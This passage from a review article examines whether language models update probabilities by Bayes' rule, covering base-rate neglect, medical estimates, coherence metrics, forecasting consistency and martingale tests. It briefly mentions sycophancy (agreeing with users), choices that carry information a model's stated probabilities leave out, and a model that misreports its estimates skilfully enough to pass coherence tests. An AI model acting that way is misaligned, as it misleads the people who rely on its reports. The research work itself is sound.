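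Grether objected that experimenters cannot control how much information a verbal description carries, and he recommended drawing balls from urns instead. When *Who is More Bayesian* reanalysed human experiments of that kind, participants' chance of choosing the cage the balls came from was over 96% of the best achievable chance. Some participants gave the sample too much weight and others gave the prior too much. But most participants only had to choose a cage, which is a weaker test than giving a probability.

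The format of the numbers also affects people's and models' estimates. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* cites an experiment in which 8% of clinicians' estimates were successful when they saw sensitivity and specificity, 34% when they saw a likelihood ratio and 73% when they saw a graph. According to *CogBias* (2026), stating the problem in counts, as in the table above, reduces base-rate neglect in both people and language models.

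### Textbook problems

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One textbook problem was to estimate the probability of disease after a positive result on a hypothetical test. The correct answer was 2%, but the median answer was 95%. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same problem 100 times in October 2023, and it almost always answered correctly.

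Older models were much worse. *Who is More Bayesian* found that GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior in the cage problems, while GPT-4 usually used Bayes' rule but made algebra mistakes. GPT-4o slightly outperformed the human participants, and the reasoning model o1 made nearly optimal choices in a smaller test. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a similar improvement on ten classic questions about beliefs, including one on base-rate neglect. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, while Gemini 1.0 Pro did so on only two.

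In 2023, changing the vocabulary of a question could still cause errors. Weisenthal (2024), in *ChatGPT and post-test probability*, asked the free version of ChatGPT (3.5) for an example of using Bayes' rule to find the probability of A given B and C. It wrote a valid formula in all 20 attempts. He then replaced the letters with Covid, a positive test and a cough. In 10 of 20 attempts, the formula used the test's sensitivity for patients in general instead of for patients with a cough. When he also used the terms "post test probability", "sensitivity" and "specificity", this happened in 16 of 20. The difference in sensitivity can be large. One study he cites put a rapid test's sensitivity at 92.6% in people with symptoms and 78.6% in people without them.

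Weisenthal also counted ChatGPT as wrong when it started from the prevalence of Covid in general instead of its prevalence among people with a cough. ChatGPT did this in 12 of 20 attempts with medical names and in 17 of 20 with the diagnostic terms added. Starting from the general prevalence is valid if the formula then treats the cough as evidence, and Weisenthal calls the error clinical, not mathematical. The results show that medical wording changed the formulas, but counting these cases as errors overstates how often ChatGPT broke the rules of probability.

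### Stated but not used

A model may seem to neglect the base rate because it does not recall it, because it has the figure but does not use it, or because it has a good reason to set it aside. Li and Rui ruled out a failure of recall by stating the base rate in the prompt. They told models that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 successful professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, or the reverse. The prompt then gave a description of "Jason", chosen at random from the 100, and asked the model to "indicate your probability" that he was one of the computer scientists. Because the selection was random, the model also had no good reason to set the base rate aside.

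Here the two sets of posterior odds should differ by a factor of 9. Dividing the logarithm of the observed ratio by the logarithm of 9 gives the base rate's weight, which should be 1. The table shows this weight for each model and for the people in the engineer and lawyer experiments.

| | Uninformative description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
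| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

When the description was uninformative, four of the six models used the base rate almost perfectly. When it fitted a stereotype, nearly all of them used the base rate less than people do. Given a description typical of a computer scientist, GPT-4o put the chance that the person was one at 78% when the base rate was 75%, and at 74% when it was 25%. These answers imply likelihood ratios of 1.2 and 8.5 for the same description, when the ratio should be the same in both cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro did well on Bini and colleagues' questions but not on this problem.

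These models could apply Bayes' rule. Li and Rui also gave 15 models problems that supplied every number, and the most capable models did better than people. In the Jason problem, replacing "indicate" with "compute", or "probability" with "posterior probability", could make a model work through Bayes' rule step by step and reverse its neglect of the base rate. This suggests that the original wording did not prompt a calculation. Models that reason by default may depend less on such cues, but all six models in the table date from 2024 or earlier.

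A test from September 2026 found that models also underused another kind of prior, their own initial view of an answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the probabilities a model gave to possible answers to an arithmetic problem, then showed it an answer from an outside source. In one example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 instead of 127. Across nine models, the weight on the initial log-odds was between 0.20 and 0.65. A weight of 0.4 would reduce initial odds of 9 to 1 in favour of 127 over 137 to 2.4 to 1, before the calculator's report was counted.

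Trust in the calculator does not justify underweighting the prior, because Bayes' rule treats a source's reliability as part of the evidence and leaves the prior's weight at 1. The weight was also higher when the same value came from a user than when it came from a tool. Shrinking a model's first guesses could be sensible if they are overconfident, but the benchmark uses those guesses unadjusted, so it cannot distinguish a correction for overconfidence from neglect of the prior.

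### When nobody states the base rate

Li and Rui's hardest problem did not state the base rates. It described "Adam" so that he resembled a graduate student in agricultural and veterinary science, and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large for the probability that he belonged to each of several fields. The models gave agricultural and veterinary science a much lower base rate than business or computer science. Their probabilities for Adam had correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with their assessments of how much he resembled a student in each field, and tended to be higher for fields with lower base rates. Yet when asked for likelihoods, the same models rated the description about equally probable whether or not he belonged to a given field, so their base rates should have determined their answers.

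GPT-4o also gave inconsistent base rates. It put the share of students in agricultural and veterinary science at 2% to 4% when asked directly, but at 10% to 30% when estimating Adam's field of study. It worked through Bayes' rule step by step only when given the last of four increasingly explicit prompts, and even a correct calculation gives the wrong answer when the prior is that inflated.

Doctors face a similar problem, because patients don't arrive with a stated probability of disease. Morgan and colleagues asked clinicians about four realistic cases, with reference answers from the medical literature, and the clinicians overestimated the probabilities both before and after testing. Rodman and colleagues gave the cases to GPT-4. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues later gave them to o1-preview, a reasoning model released in September 2024 (*Superhuman performance of a large language model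 on the reasoning tasks*, 2024). The table shows the median estimate before a test and after a positive result, with 100 answers per model.

| Condition | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% → 46–65% | 70% → 94.9% | 72% → 95% | 80% → 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% → 3–9% | 0.3% → 2.8% | 1.4% → 7.8% | 5% → 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 1–4.4% → 2–11% | 5% → 10.9% | 2.5% → 68.7% | 10% → 70% |
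| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% → 0–8.3% | 15% → 90% | 25.6% → 90% | 20% → 80% |

Comparing the two figures in each cell helps separate a bad prior from a bad update. For cardiac ischaemia (reduced blood flow to the heart), GPT-4 gave a reasonable probability of 2.5% before the test but 68.7% after it. The reference figures imply a likelihood ratio of 2.0 to 2.7, and applying a ratio of 2.2 to even odds gives 68.7%. GPT-4 therefore seems to have neglected the base rate, although it may also have overrated the test. The update by o1-preview implies a ratio of 2.3, which is consistent with the literature.

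The pneumonia error began with o1-preview's initial estimate of 70%. Applying the reference likelihood ratio of about 2.6 to that estimate gives 86%, which is already 21 points above the top of the reference range. For breast cancer, GPT-4 reached an acceptable final answer because an update that was too small offset a prior that was about five times too high. This answer would have counted as a success if only the final probability had been scored.

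In the urinary tract infection case, a 65-year-old man had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. He had bacteria in his urine but no symptomatic infection. Rodman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 accepted the question's description of the case as an infection, a mistake that some clinicians avoided. This is an error in choosing the patient group, since the base rate among people with painful infections does not apply to this man.

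By late 2024, models had largely stopped neglecting base rates in textbook problems, but they could still be badly wrong when they weren't given the base rate. Reasoning before answering fixed the estimate in the heart case but left the estimates in the pneumonia and urinary cases far too high.

Language models may get bad priors from how often diseases appear in text. *MoBayes* (2026) compares a language model acting alone as a doctor with a system that passes symptoms to a separate Bayesian calculator. The model acting alone did much worse on the rarest third of 49 diseases, which *MoBayes* attributes partly to medical texts mentioning common diseases more often. But a doctor who used base rates perfectly would also miss rare diseases more often, because the same symptoms usually have a more common cause. Lower accuracy on rare diseases alone doesn't show that the model's priors were wrong.

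### A doctor, a nurse and an operation

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) compared each posterior with the one implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods, as Atwell and colleagues did. They collected 420 responses from each of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to answer in a fixed format, and compared them with the responses of 294 people from a 2019 experiment. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then was told that the man (or the woman) had recently performed surgery and estimated again. It also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery.

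GPT-4o's median prior that the man was the doctor was 73%, and Claude's was 67%. In at least 99% of trials, the models gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the posterior must be 100% whatever the prior. The human participants' answers allowed for some nurses who perform surgery, and their posteriors were close to the values their own inputs implied.

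All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it gave the likelihoods first, but its median posterior was 95% when it gave them last. Moving from 67% to 95% for the man implies that doctors are only about nine times as likely as nurses to perform surgery, which contradicts the 0% likelihood Claude then gave for nurses. The order also had a large effect on GPT-4o and a smaller one on people. Claude's posteriors may have matched its likelihoods when it gave the likelihoods first because the 0% was already in the conversation.

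The same 0% makes the experiment a weak test of base-rate use, because any prior above zero gives the same posterior. A second experiment, with 840 responses per model, replaced the doctor and nurse with a pilot and a flight attendant, and surgery with talking to air traffic control. It had the same limitation because the likelihood ratio was infinite in 99.0% of GPT-4o's trials and 95.6% of Claude's.

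Later in those conversations, the models rated someone who said that if a man and a woman had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. On a scale of 1 to 7, GPT-4o's median ratings for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness were all 2, and Claude's were all 1, while people's medians were 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had used gender in their own estimates. But if no nurse performs surgery, the man and the woman must both be doctors, and the difference in base rates between men and women no longer matters. By the figures the models gave in the first experiment, they were right to reject the claim as inaccurate, though that does not explain why they also rated it so unfair.

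## Checking a model's updates against its own probabilities

Most real questions have no exact posterior, because nobody knows the true likelihoods. Researchers can still ask a model for its own prior, likelihoods and posterior, and check whether the posterior follows from the other two by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of diabetes at 30%. It also estimates that 60% of people with diabetes would have a glucose reading as high as this patient's, compared with 15% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is 4, so prior odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7, and the model's own numbers imply a posterior of 63.2%. If the model then sees the reading and answers 80%, it has broken Bayes' rule.

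The check cannot show which of the model's numbers is wrong. Given the stated likelihoods, an answer of 80% would follow from a prior of 50%, so the model may have neglected the base rate. Given the stated prior, the same answer would follow from a likelihood ratio of 9.3, so the model may be treating the reading as stronger evidence than its stated likelihoods suggest. Atwell and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

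### Diabetes records

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) ran the check on real patient records. The researchers split each patient's measurements at random into two sets, showed a model one set and asked whether the patient was diabetic. They then revealed the other set in a second message and asked again. The model had to answer with a single letter, T or F, and the token probabilities of the letters gave its prior and posterior. The researchers also elicited the likelihoods and computed the posterior those likelihoods implied.

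The average squared difference between the model's stated posterior and the implied one was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, a typical miss of about 24 percentage points. It was between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every model except GPT-4o, the stated posterior predicted the diagnosis less accurately than both the implied posterior and the model's first answer, so seeing the rest of the record made the predictions worse.

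The single-letter format may explain part of this. A model that picks the likelier diagnosis can put nearly all its probability on one letter, as the larger models in BayesBench may have done with coin flips. Squared error penalizes that heavily when the diagnosis is wrong. The implied posterior's better score also doesn't prove that the likelihoods were good. If they were nearly uninformative, the implied posterior would stay close to the first answer, which already scored better than the second.

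### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran and colleagues tested whether a model's updates at least rise and fall with its own likelihoods. They used GPT-4o to write a dataset with ten categories, such as novelists. Each category has at least five options, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening lines of conversation. One item compares Jane Austen with William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The likelihood is the probability the model gives that phrase after the speaker names Austen as a favourite author. The posterior is the probability it gives Austen's name after the phrase.

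Nobody can list every possible favourite author, so Imran and colleagues compared options in pairs, which makes P(E) cancel. For options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x:

expected update = log[P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]
observed update = log[P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log[P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Under Bayes' rule, the observed update equals the expected update. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between them over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and opening lines. The table compares a small and a large model from each of five families. The slope is the change in the observed update per unit of expected update, and the last column gives the share of updates in the expected direction.

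| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

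Larger models scored higher in every family, with one exception among the GPT-2 models. Across all models, the BCC correlated with the logarithm of parameter count at 0.906. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks.

However, a correlation does not measure the size of the updates. A model whose updates were always half as large as its likelihoods required would still have a perfect BCC of 1. No model in the table had a slope as high as 0.5. With the larger Llama model's slope of 0.46, the glucose reading would raise the diabetes estimate from 30% to about 45%, instead of 63.2%.

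Measurement error may explain some of the apparent conservatism in these slopes. Random error in the likelihoods flattens the slope, just as a noisy prior biases the prior's weight in Grether's regression. The slopes were lowest for the evidence to which the models assigned the lowest probability. The log-probability of a long phrase is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so much of its variation may come from the wording rather than the author.

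Measuring the size of the errors instead can reverse the ranking of two models. Imran and colleagues define the Bayesian Coherence Error as the average squared difference between the expected and observed updates. Suppose a small model's likelihoods imply updates of +0.5 or −0.5 in log-odds, but its actual updates are +0.2 or −0.2 at random. Its BCC is 0 and its error is 0.29. A larger model has expected updates of +2 or −2, and its actual updates are always half the expected ones. Its BCC is 1 and its error is 1. The larger model responds far more sensibly to the evidence, yet its error is over three times as large because its likelihoods imply larger updates. A model that gives every token the same probability has zero error, since it expects no update and makes none.

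This could explain a conflict with earlier work. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found in 2023 that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, and Imran and colleagues suspect that the error measure in that study hid an improvement. But updates half the right size still harm someone who acts on a model's probabilities, so a higher BCC helps that person only if the slope rises too. The slope rose in four of the five model families but stayed well below 1. The models tested from these families were all base models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering.

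### When breaking Bayes' rule helps

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) treat a model as a rule that turns a prior and some evidence into a posterior. They call the rule's deviation from a Bayesian update the information processing gap. They measure it, as Filbry and colleagues describe, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's posterior and the product of its own prior and likelihoods, for four fixed hypotheses. In the diabetes example, the gap between 80% and 63.2% would be 0.07 or 0.08, depending on which is the reference.

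Chen and colleagues tried several ways of having a model incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. How far a model's updates depart from Bayes' rule therefore depends on the procedure as well as the model. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance than an exact Bayesian calculation.

Bayes' rule makes the best use of a prior and likelihoods only if they are right. Suppose the model estimates that the high glucose reading is four times as common in people with diabetes, but it is really twice as common. The correct posterior is then 46.2%. An exact calculation from the model's numbers gives 63.2%, but a conservative model that gives the evidence half its weight in log-odds arrives at 46.2%, because its conservatism cancels the error in its likelihoods.

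Likelihoods can also mislead when evidence overlaps. Two blood tests that both measure sugar might each have a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying them as if they were independent raises the estimate from 30% to 87.3%. If the second test adds little and the true combined ratio is 5, the right answer is 68.2%. A model that estimates the probability from all the patient's information at once might come closer, because its training data describes many patients with both results.

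Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, since exact reasoning from it does worse than a heuristic. The likelihoods the models give apparently leave out some of the knowledge behind a good posterior. With the diabetes records, however, the implied posterior usually beat the model's own. Both results can hold if the likelihoods were the weaker numbers in Chen and colleagues' experiments and the single-letter posteriors were weaker in the diabetes experiments. The difference matters for a system that takes likelihoods from a model and combines them by formula, because the formula can make the answer better or worse.

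### Separate conversations and shared ones

A set of numbers can follow Bayes' rule only if it forms a probability distribution in the first place. Filbry and colleagues tested this with 30 scenarios based on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. Ten scenarios asked about an event and its opposite, whose probabilities must add up to 100%. Ten asked about a series of increasingly demanding thresholds, where the probability must never rise. The other ten asked about the same event in two different wordings. These are some of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a low reasoning setting, gave in separate conversations:

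| Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% |
| When October 2026 ends, will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass? | 60% | 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

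The Taiwan answers add up to 123%. If the model bought bets at these prices, a bookmaker could sell it both bets for $1.23 and would always pay out exactly $1.

When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in the same conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, another reasoning model. They also fell for Qwen 2.5 32B, which answers without reasoning. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but don't use the same estimates in different conversations. Seeing an earlier answer makes the task much easier, since a model that sees its answer of 35%, for example, only has to subtract it from 100%.

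The counts for separate conversations probably overstate the problem, because any difference between two answers counts as a violation. Filbry and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model could fail the test even if it were asked the same question twice. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that repeated answers varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale and least near its ends. Questions about uncertain events would therefore produce the most false alarms. Zhu and Griffiths also found systematic departures from the rules of probability that resembled people's, so randomness is not the whole explanation.

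One pair of wordings also isn't equivalent. Qwen 2.5 32B gave a 70% probability that courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots and a 60% probability that they would "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so these answers make sense, but they count as a violation.

Incoherence between conversations matters most when a system assembles its answer from several separate calls to a model. In an example from Kotawala (2026), four outcomes, exactly one of which can happen, received probabilities of 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%, a total of 250%. Retrieving more information, telling the model that the outcomes were mutually exclusive and asking another model to combine the answers each failed to fix such errors or made them worse. Dividing each number by 2.5 would make the total 100% but wouldn't show which of the original estimates were too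 high.

### 20 Questions

Filbry and colleagues also used 20 Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model supplies both the likelihoods and the posterior, so the test measures only whether they agree. In separate prompts, the model estimates how likely each answer is for each animal still on its list. Given all the questions and answers so far, it also estimates how likely each animal is to fit them. If all the animals on the list start out equally probable, this last estimate should be proportional to the product of the likelihoods of the answers for that animal.

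Small differences in confidence compound in this product. Suppose a model is 95% sure of each answer for one animal and 85% sure for another. After one question, the first animal is 1.1 times as probable as the second, but after ten it is 3.0 times as probable. A model that forms a general impression of how well each animal fits could easily miss this difference.

Without reasoning, all five models' probabilities drifted far from the product of their own likelihoods within a few questions. By the end, they gave the right animal a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an agent using Bayes' rule would. The weakest models almost never identified the animal. Reasoning greatly reduced the inconsistency in Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

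Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for "Yes" and "No" when reasoning was off and stated probabilities when it was on, so some of the improvement could come from how they extracted the numbers rather than from reasoning. The model also judged each animal against the full list of answers every time, so it never had to update its previous estimate. The game tests whether a model can combine ten clues consistently, which is easier than keeping a running probability over ten turns.

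### The total-probability check

Likelihoods are awkward to elicit because people seldom ask how probable a piece of evidence would be if a claim were true. The law of total probability provides a check that needs only ordinary forecasts:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Suppose a model gives a patient of unknown age a 20% chance of heart disease. It also gives a 40% chance that the patient is over 65, and puts the risk of heart disease at 45% if so and 10% if not. These figures imply an overall risk of 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 24%, not the 20% the model gave directly. A bookmaker could buy a bet from the model for 20 cents that pays $1 if the patient has heart disease. The bookmaker could then sell the model two $1 bets, one that the patient has heart disease and is over 65 for 18 cents, and one that the patient has heart disease and is not over 65 for 6 cents. The payouts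 cancel, so the model loses 4 cents whether or not the patient has heart disease.

If B is evidence that has not yet arrived, the equation means that the present estimate equals the weighted average of the possible future estimates. This is the martingale property for a single update.

Consistency checks are useful in forecasting because nobody can score a prediction until the event has happened. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether forecasting models gave consistent answers to logically related questions. Their measure is based on arbitrage, the risk-free profit a trader could make from the inconsistencies. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning a presidential election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if the party wins. The trader collects $1.20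 and pays out at most $1. Imran and colleagues, summarizing this and earlier work, report that larger models broke consistency rules less often than smaller ones.

Measuring the guaranteed profit a bookmaker could make from a pair of forecasts distinguishes a pair that adds up to 101% from one that adds up to 120%. Filbry and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between them, reasoning that a bookmaker can make any guaranteed profit large by raising the stakes. That is a good argument about betting, but the difference matters a great deal to someone relying on the forecasts.

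*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* applies the total-probability check to medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. The models were GPT-5 (on minimal and high reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model estimated a patient's risk without knowing some detail, the probability of each value of that detail, and the risk given each value. The error is the difference between the direct estimate and the weighted average, as a share of the direct estimate. In the example above, it would be 4/20, or 20%.

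The four language models were usually much less consistent than a random forest, a standard statistical method, trained on the true frequencies. None of the four was consistently the best, and more reasoning in GPT-5 did not reliably solve the problem. Writing out steps helps with a calculation when the numbers are in the prompt, but in this test the model had to produce numbers that agreed across several questions.

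### Do choices match stated probabilities?

A model's stated probability is of limited use if the model doesn't base its decisions on it. In the same medical cases, each model also chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, in a separate conversation so that it couldn't follow the number it had written. If a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% risk but diagnoses only one group, and that group turns out to be ill more often, its choices reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out.

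*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* found that, in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the model's choice contained some information about the true diagnosis that its stated probability did not. For most models the amount was small. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout and by 4.9% to 6.2% for the others. Rounding could explain a little of this, since a model that rounds both 28% and 32% to 30% discards a difference that might still affect its choice.

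The models' choices generally moved in the right direction as the stated risk rose, clearly so in nine of the 16 combinations. Only Llama 4 Scout's choices in the fever cases clearly broke the pattern. But the models that did well on these tests did not necessarily do well on the total-probability check. A model's stated risk can predict its decision about each patient well even if its estimates for different descriptions of the same patient are inconsistent with each other.

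People disagree about whether such numbers should be called "beliefs". In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) describes a listener objecting to the word and the speaker replying that people's beliefs aren't clearly defined or consistent either. The tests do not settle the disagreement, because although a model that passes them behaves like a rational decision-maker who holds the stated probabilities, a model that misreported its estimates skilfully enough could also pass.

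Pal and colleagues found much larger mismatches when models placed bets. They asked models for the probabilities of events on Metaculus, a forecasting site, then showed them the market's probabilities and asked them to bet. The prompt specified whether to maximise expected money or the expected logarithm of money, so there was a best bet for any probability. No model bet in line with its own estimate more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against theirs. Most of the models had bet correctly in simple artificial cases such as a fair coin.

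The bets were not directly comparable with the estimates, because the models saw the market's probability only after giving their own. Suppose a model's estimate is 70% and the market's is 40%. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, the model should stake (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or half its money, on the event happening. If it treats the market price as evidence and lowers its estimate to 45%, it should stake only 8.3%. This adjustment could explain bets that were too small, but not bets on the wrong side, since 45% is still above the market price. The wrong-side bets weren't random, because the models mostly chose the same sides under both objectives.

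Researchers can also infer a model's probabilities from its actions alone. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes reasoning models that propose batches of experiments, see the results and propose more. It compares directly elicited probabilities with an "action belief", calculated from how the model distributes each batch over the available options. The models overreacted to new data, and the first results seemed to overwrite most of their prior. However, an action belief is an imperfect measure of probability, because a good experimenter sometimes tests an unlikely option when the result would be especially informative.

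## Whether a model's next update can be predicted

In the total-probability check, researchers ask a model in advance what estimate it would give in each possible case. They can also record how its estimates actually change and test whether the current estimate predicts the next change, which it should not do under the martingale property.

### Why a coherent estimate has no expected drift

The property follows from Bayes' rule in three lines. Suppose the evidence will take exactly one of several values, e. The expected posterior weights each possible posterior by the chance of the evidence that leads to it:

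expected posterior = Σ P(e) × P(C | e)
= Σ P(e | C) × P(C)
= P(C)

The second line replaces P(e) × P(C | e) with P(e | C) × P(C), which is equal by Bayes' rule. The third line holds because the probabilities of all possible results add up to 1 if the claim is true.

In the diabetes example, the prior is 30%, and a high glucose reading occurs in 60% of people with diabetes and 15% of people without it. A high reading therefore has a 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 28.5% chance and raises the estimate to 63.2%. A lower reading has a 71.5% chance and reduces the estimate to 16.8%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by these chances, is 30%, the same as the prior. A coherent doctor can therefore predict that the estimate will probably fall, but the expected change is zero because the less likely rise is larger.

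A forecaster who never changes the estimate passes this test. So does one who tosses a coin and goes from 30% to 40% on heads and to 20% on tails, although the coin has nothing to do with diabetes.

A coherent forecaster can also fail this test. Her average update is zero under her own probabilities, but a researcher averages her updates over the reports that actually arrive. For example, a forecaster may believe her sources are right 90% of the time when they are right 65% of the time. If she starts at 25%, she moves to 75% after a supporting report and to 3.6% after a contrary one. She expects supporting reports 30% of the time, which would keep her average estimate at 25%. They actually arrive 42.5% of the time, so her average estimate rises to 33.9%.

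### Letting a model generate the evidence

One way to avoid this problem is to have the model generate the evidence as well as the estimates, so that its own probabilities determine what happens. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, did this with exchangeable data, meaning a series whose order carries no information. For such data, a coherent model must give the same prediction for the next item as for any later one:

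P(next item is z | data so far) = P(kth item from now is z | data so far)

Suppose a coin has landed on heads 15 times in 50 tosses, and every bias was equally likely at the start. The chance of heads on the next toss is 16/52, or 30.8%. If a forecaster first simulates one more toss using that probability, the chance becomes 17/53 after simulated heads and 16/53 after simulated tails. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 16/52, because a simulated toss provides no new information about the coin.

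Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the other 50. If the simulation changes the model's predictions on average, they have changed without any new data, an error the paper calls "introspective hallucination". The predictions could then depend on the order in which the company simulates the patients.

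Falck and colleagues had each model continue a series many times and computed three statistics. T1 measures whether the average generated value changes along the continuation. T2 measures whether one generated value helps predict the change between two later ones. T3 measures how much estimates of the underlying quantity, such as the coin's bias, vary between continuations. It represents the model's uncertainty, and in a Bayesian model it roughly halves when the amount of data quadruples. They compared each statistic with its value for a Bayesian model that generated continuations in the same way.

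| Experiment | Data shown | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads | 50 tosses | 25 or 100 tosses |
| Normally distributed numbers with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1 | 100 numbers | 50 numbers |
| Patient records in words, with the disease in 70% of patients who have a symptom and 30% of the others | 80 patients | 40 patients |

The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Over 25 coin tosses, most of them stayed within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 tosses. In the experiment with normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. With the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian range. On T3, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as the data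 grew, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen little data.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. The violations over short continuations are better evidence for this than those over long ones, because small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each item has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 items and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues also suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin tosses than the largest GPT-3 model. All of these models generated their continuations without reasoning and are now at least three years old.

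### Answering the same question repeatedly

Because few people use a language model to generate random numbers, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the property on multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They told two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to answer the same question repeatedly, writing one letter per line. Before each answer, the researchers recorded the token probabilities of the options. The model could see its earlier answers, but these came from its own probabilities and contained no new information, so the probabilities should have stayed the same on average.

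For one CommonsenseQA question given to Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list of earlier answers eventually gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty, because the list is varied when several options seem plausible to the model and repetitive when one dominates. They note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

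They propose two remedies. One is to ask the question several times in separate conversations and put the answers at the start of the list as "seeds". The other is to fine-tune the model with a penalty, which they call the self-consistency loss, so that its early probabilities match its later ones. Each remedy reduced the drift, and combining them worked best.

Stable probabilities can still be inaccurate. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right.

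| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78% | 10.7 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 12.7 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 19.7 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 6.7 |

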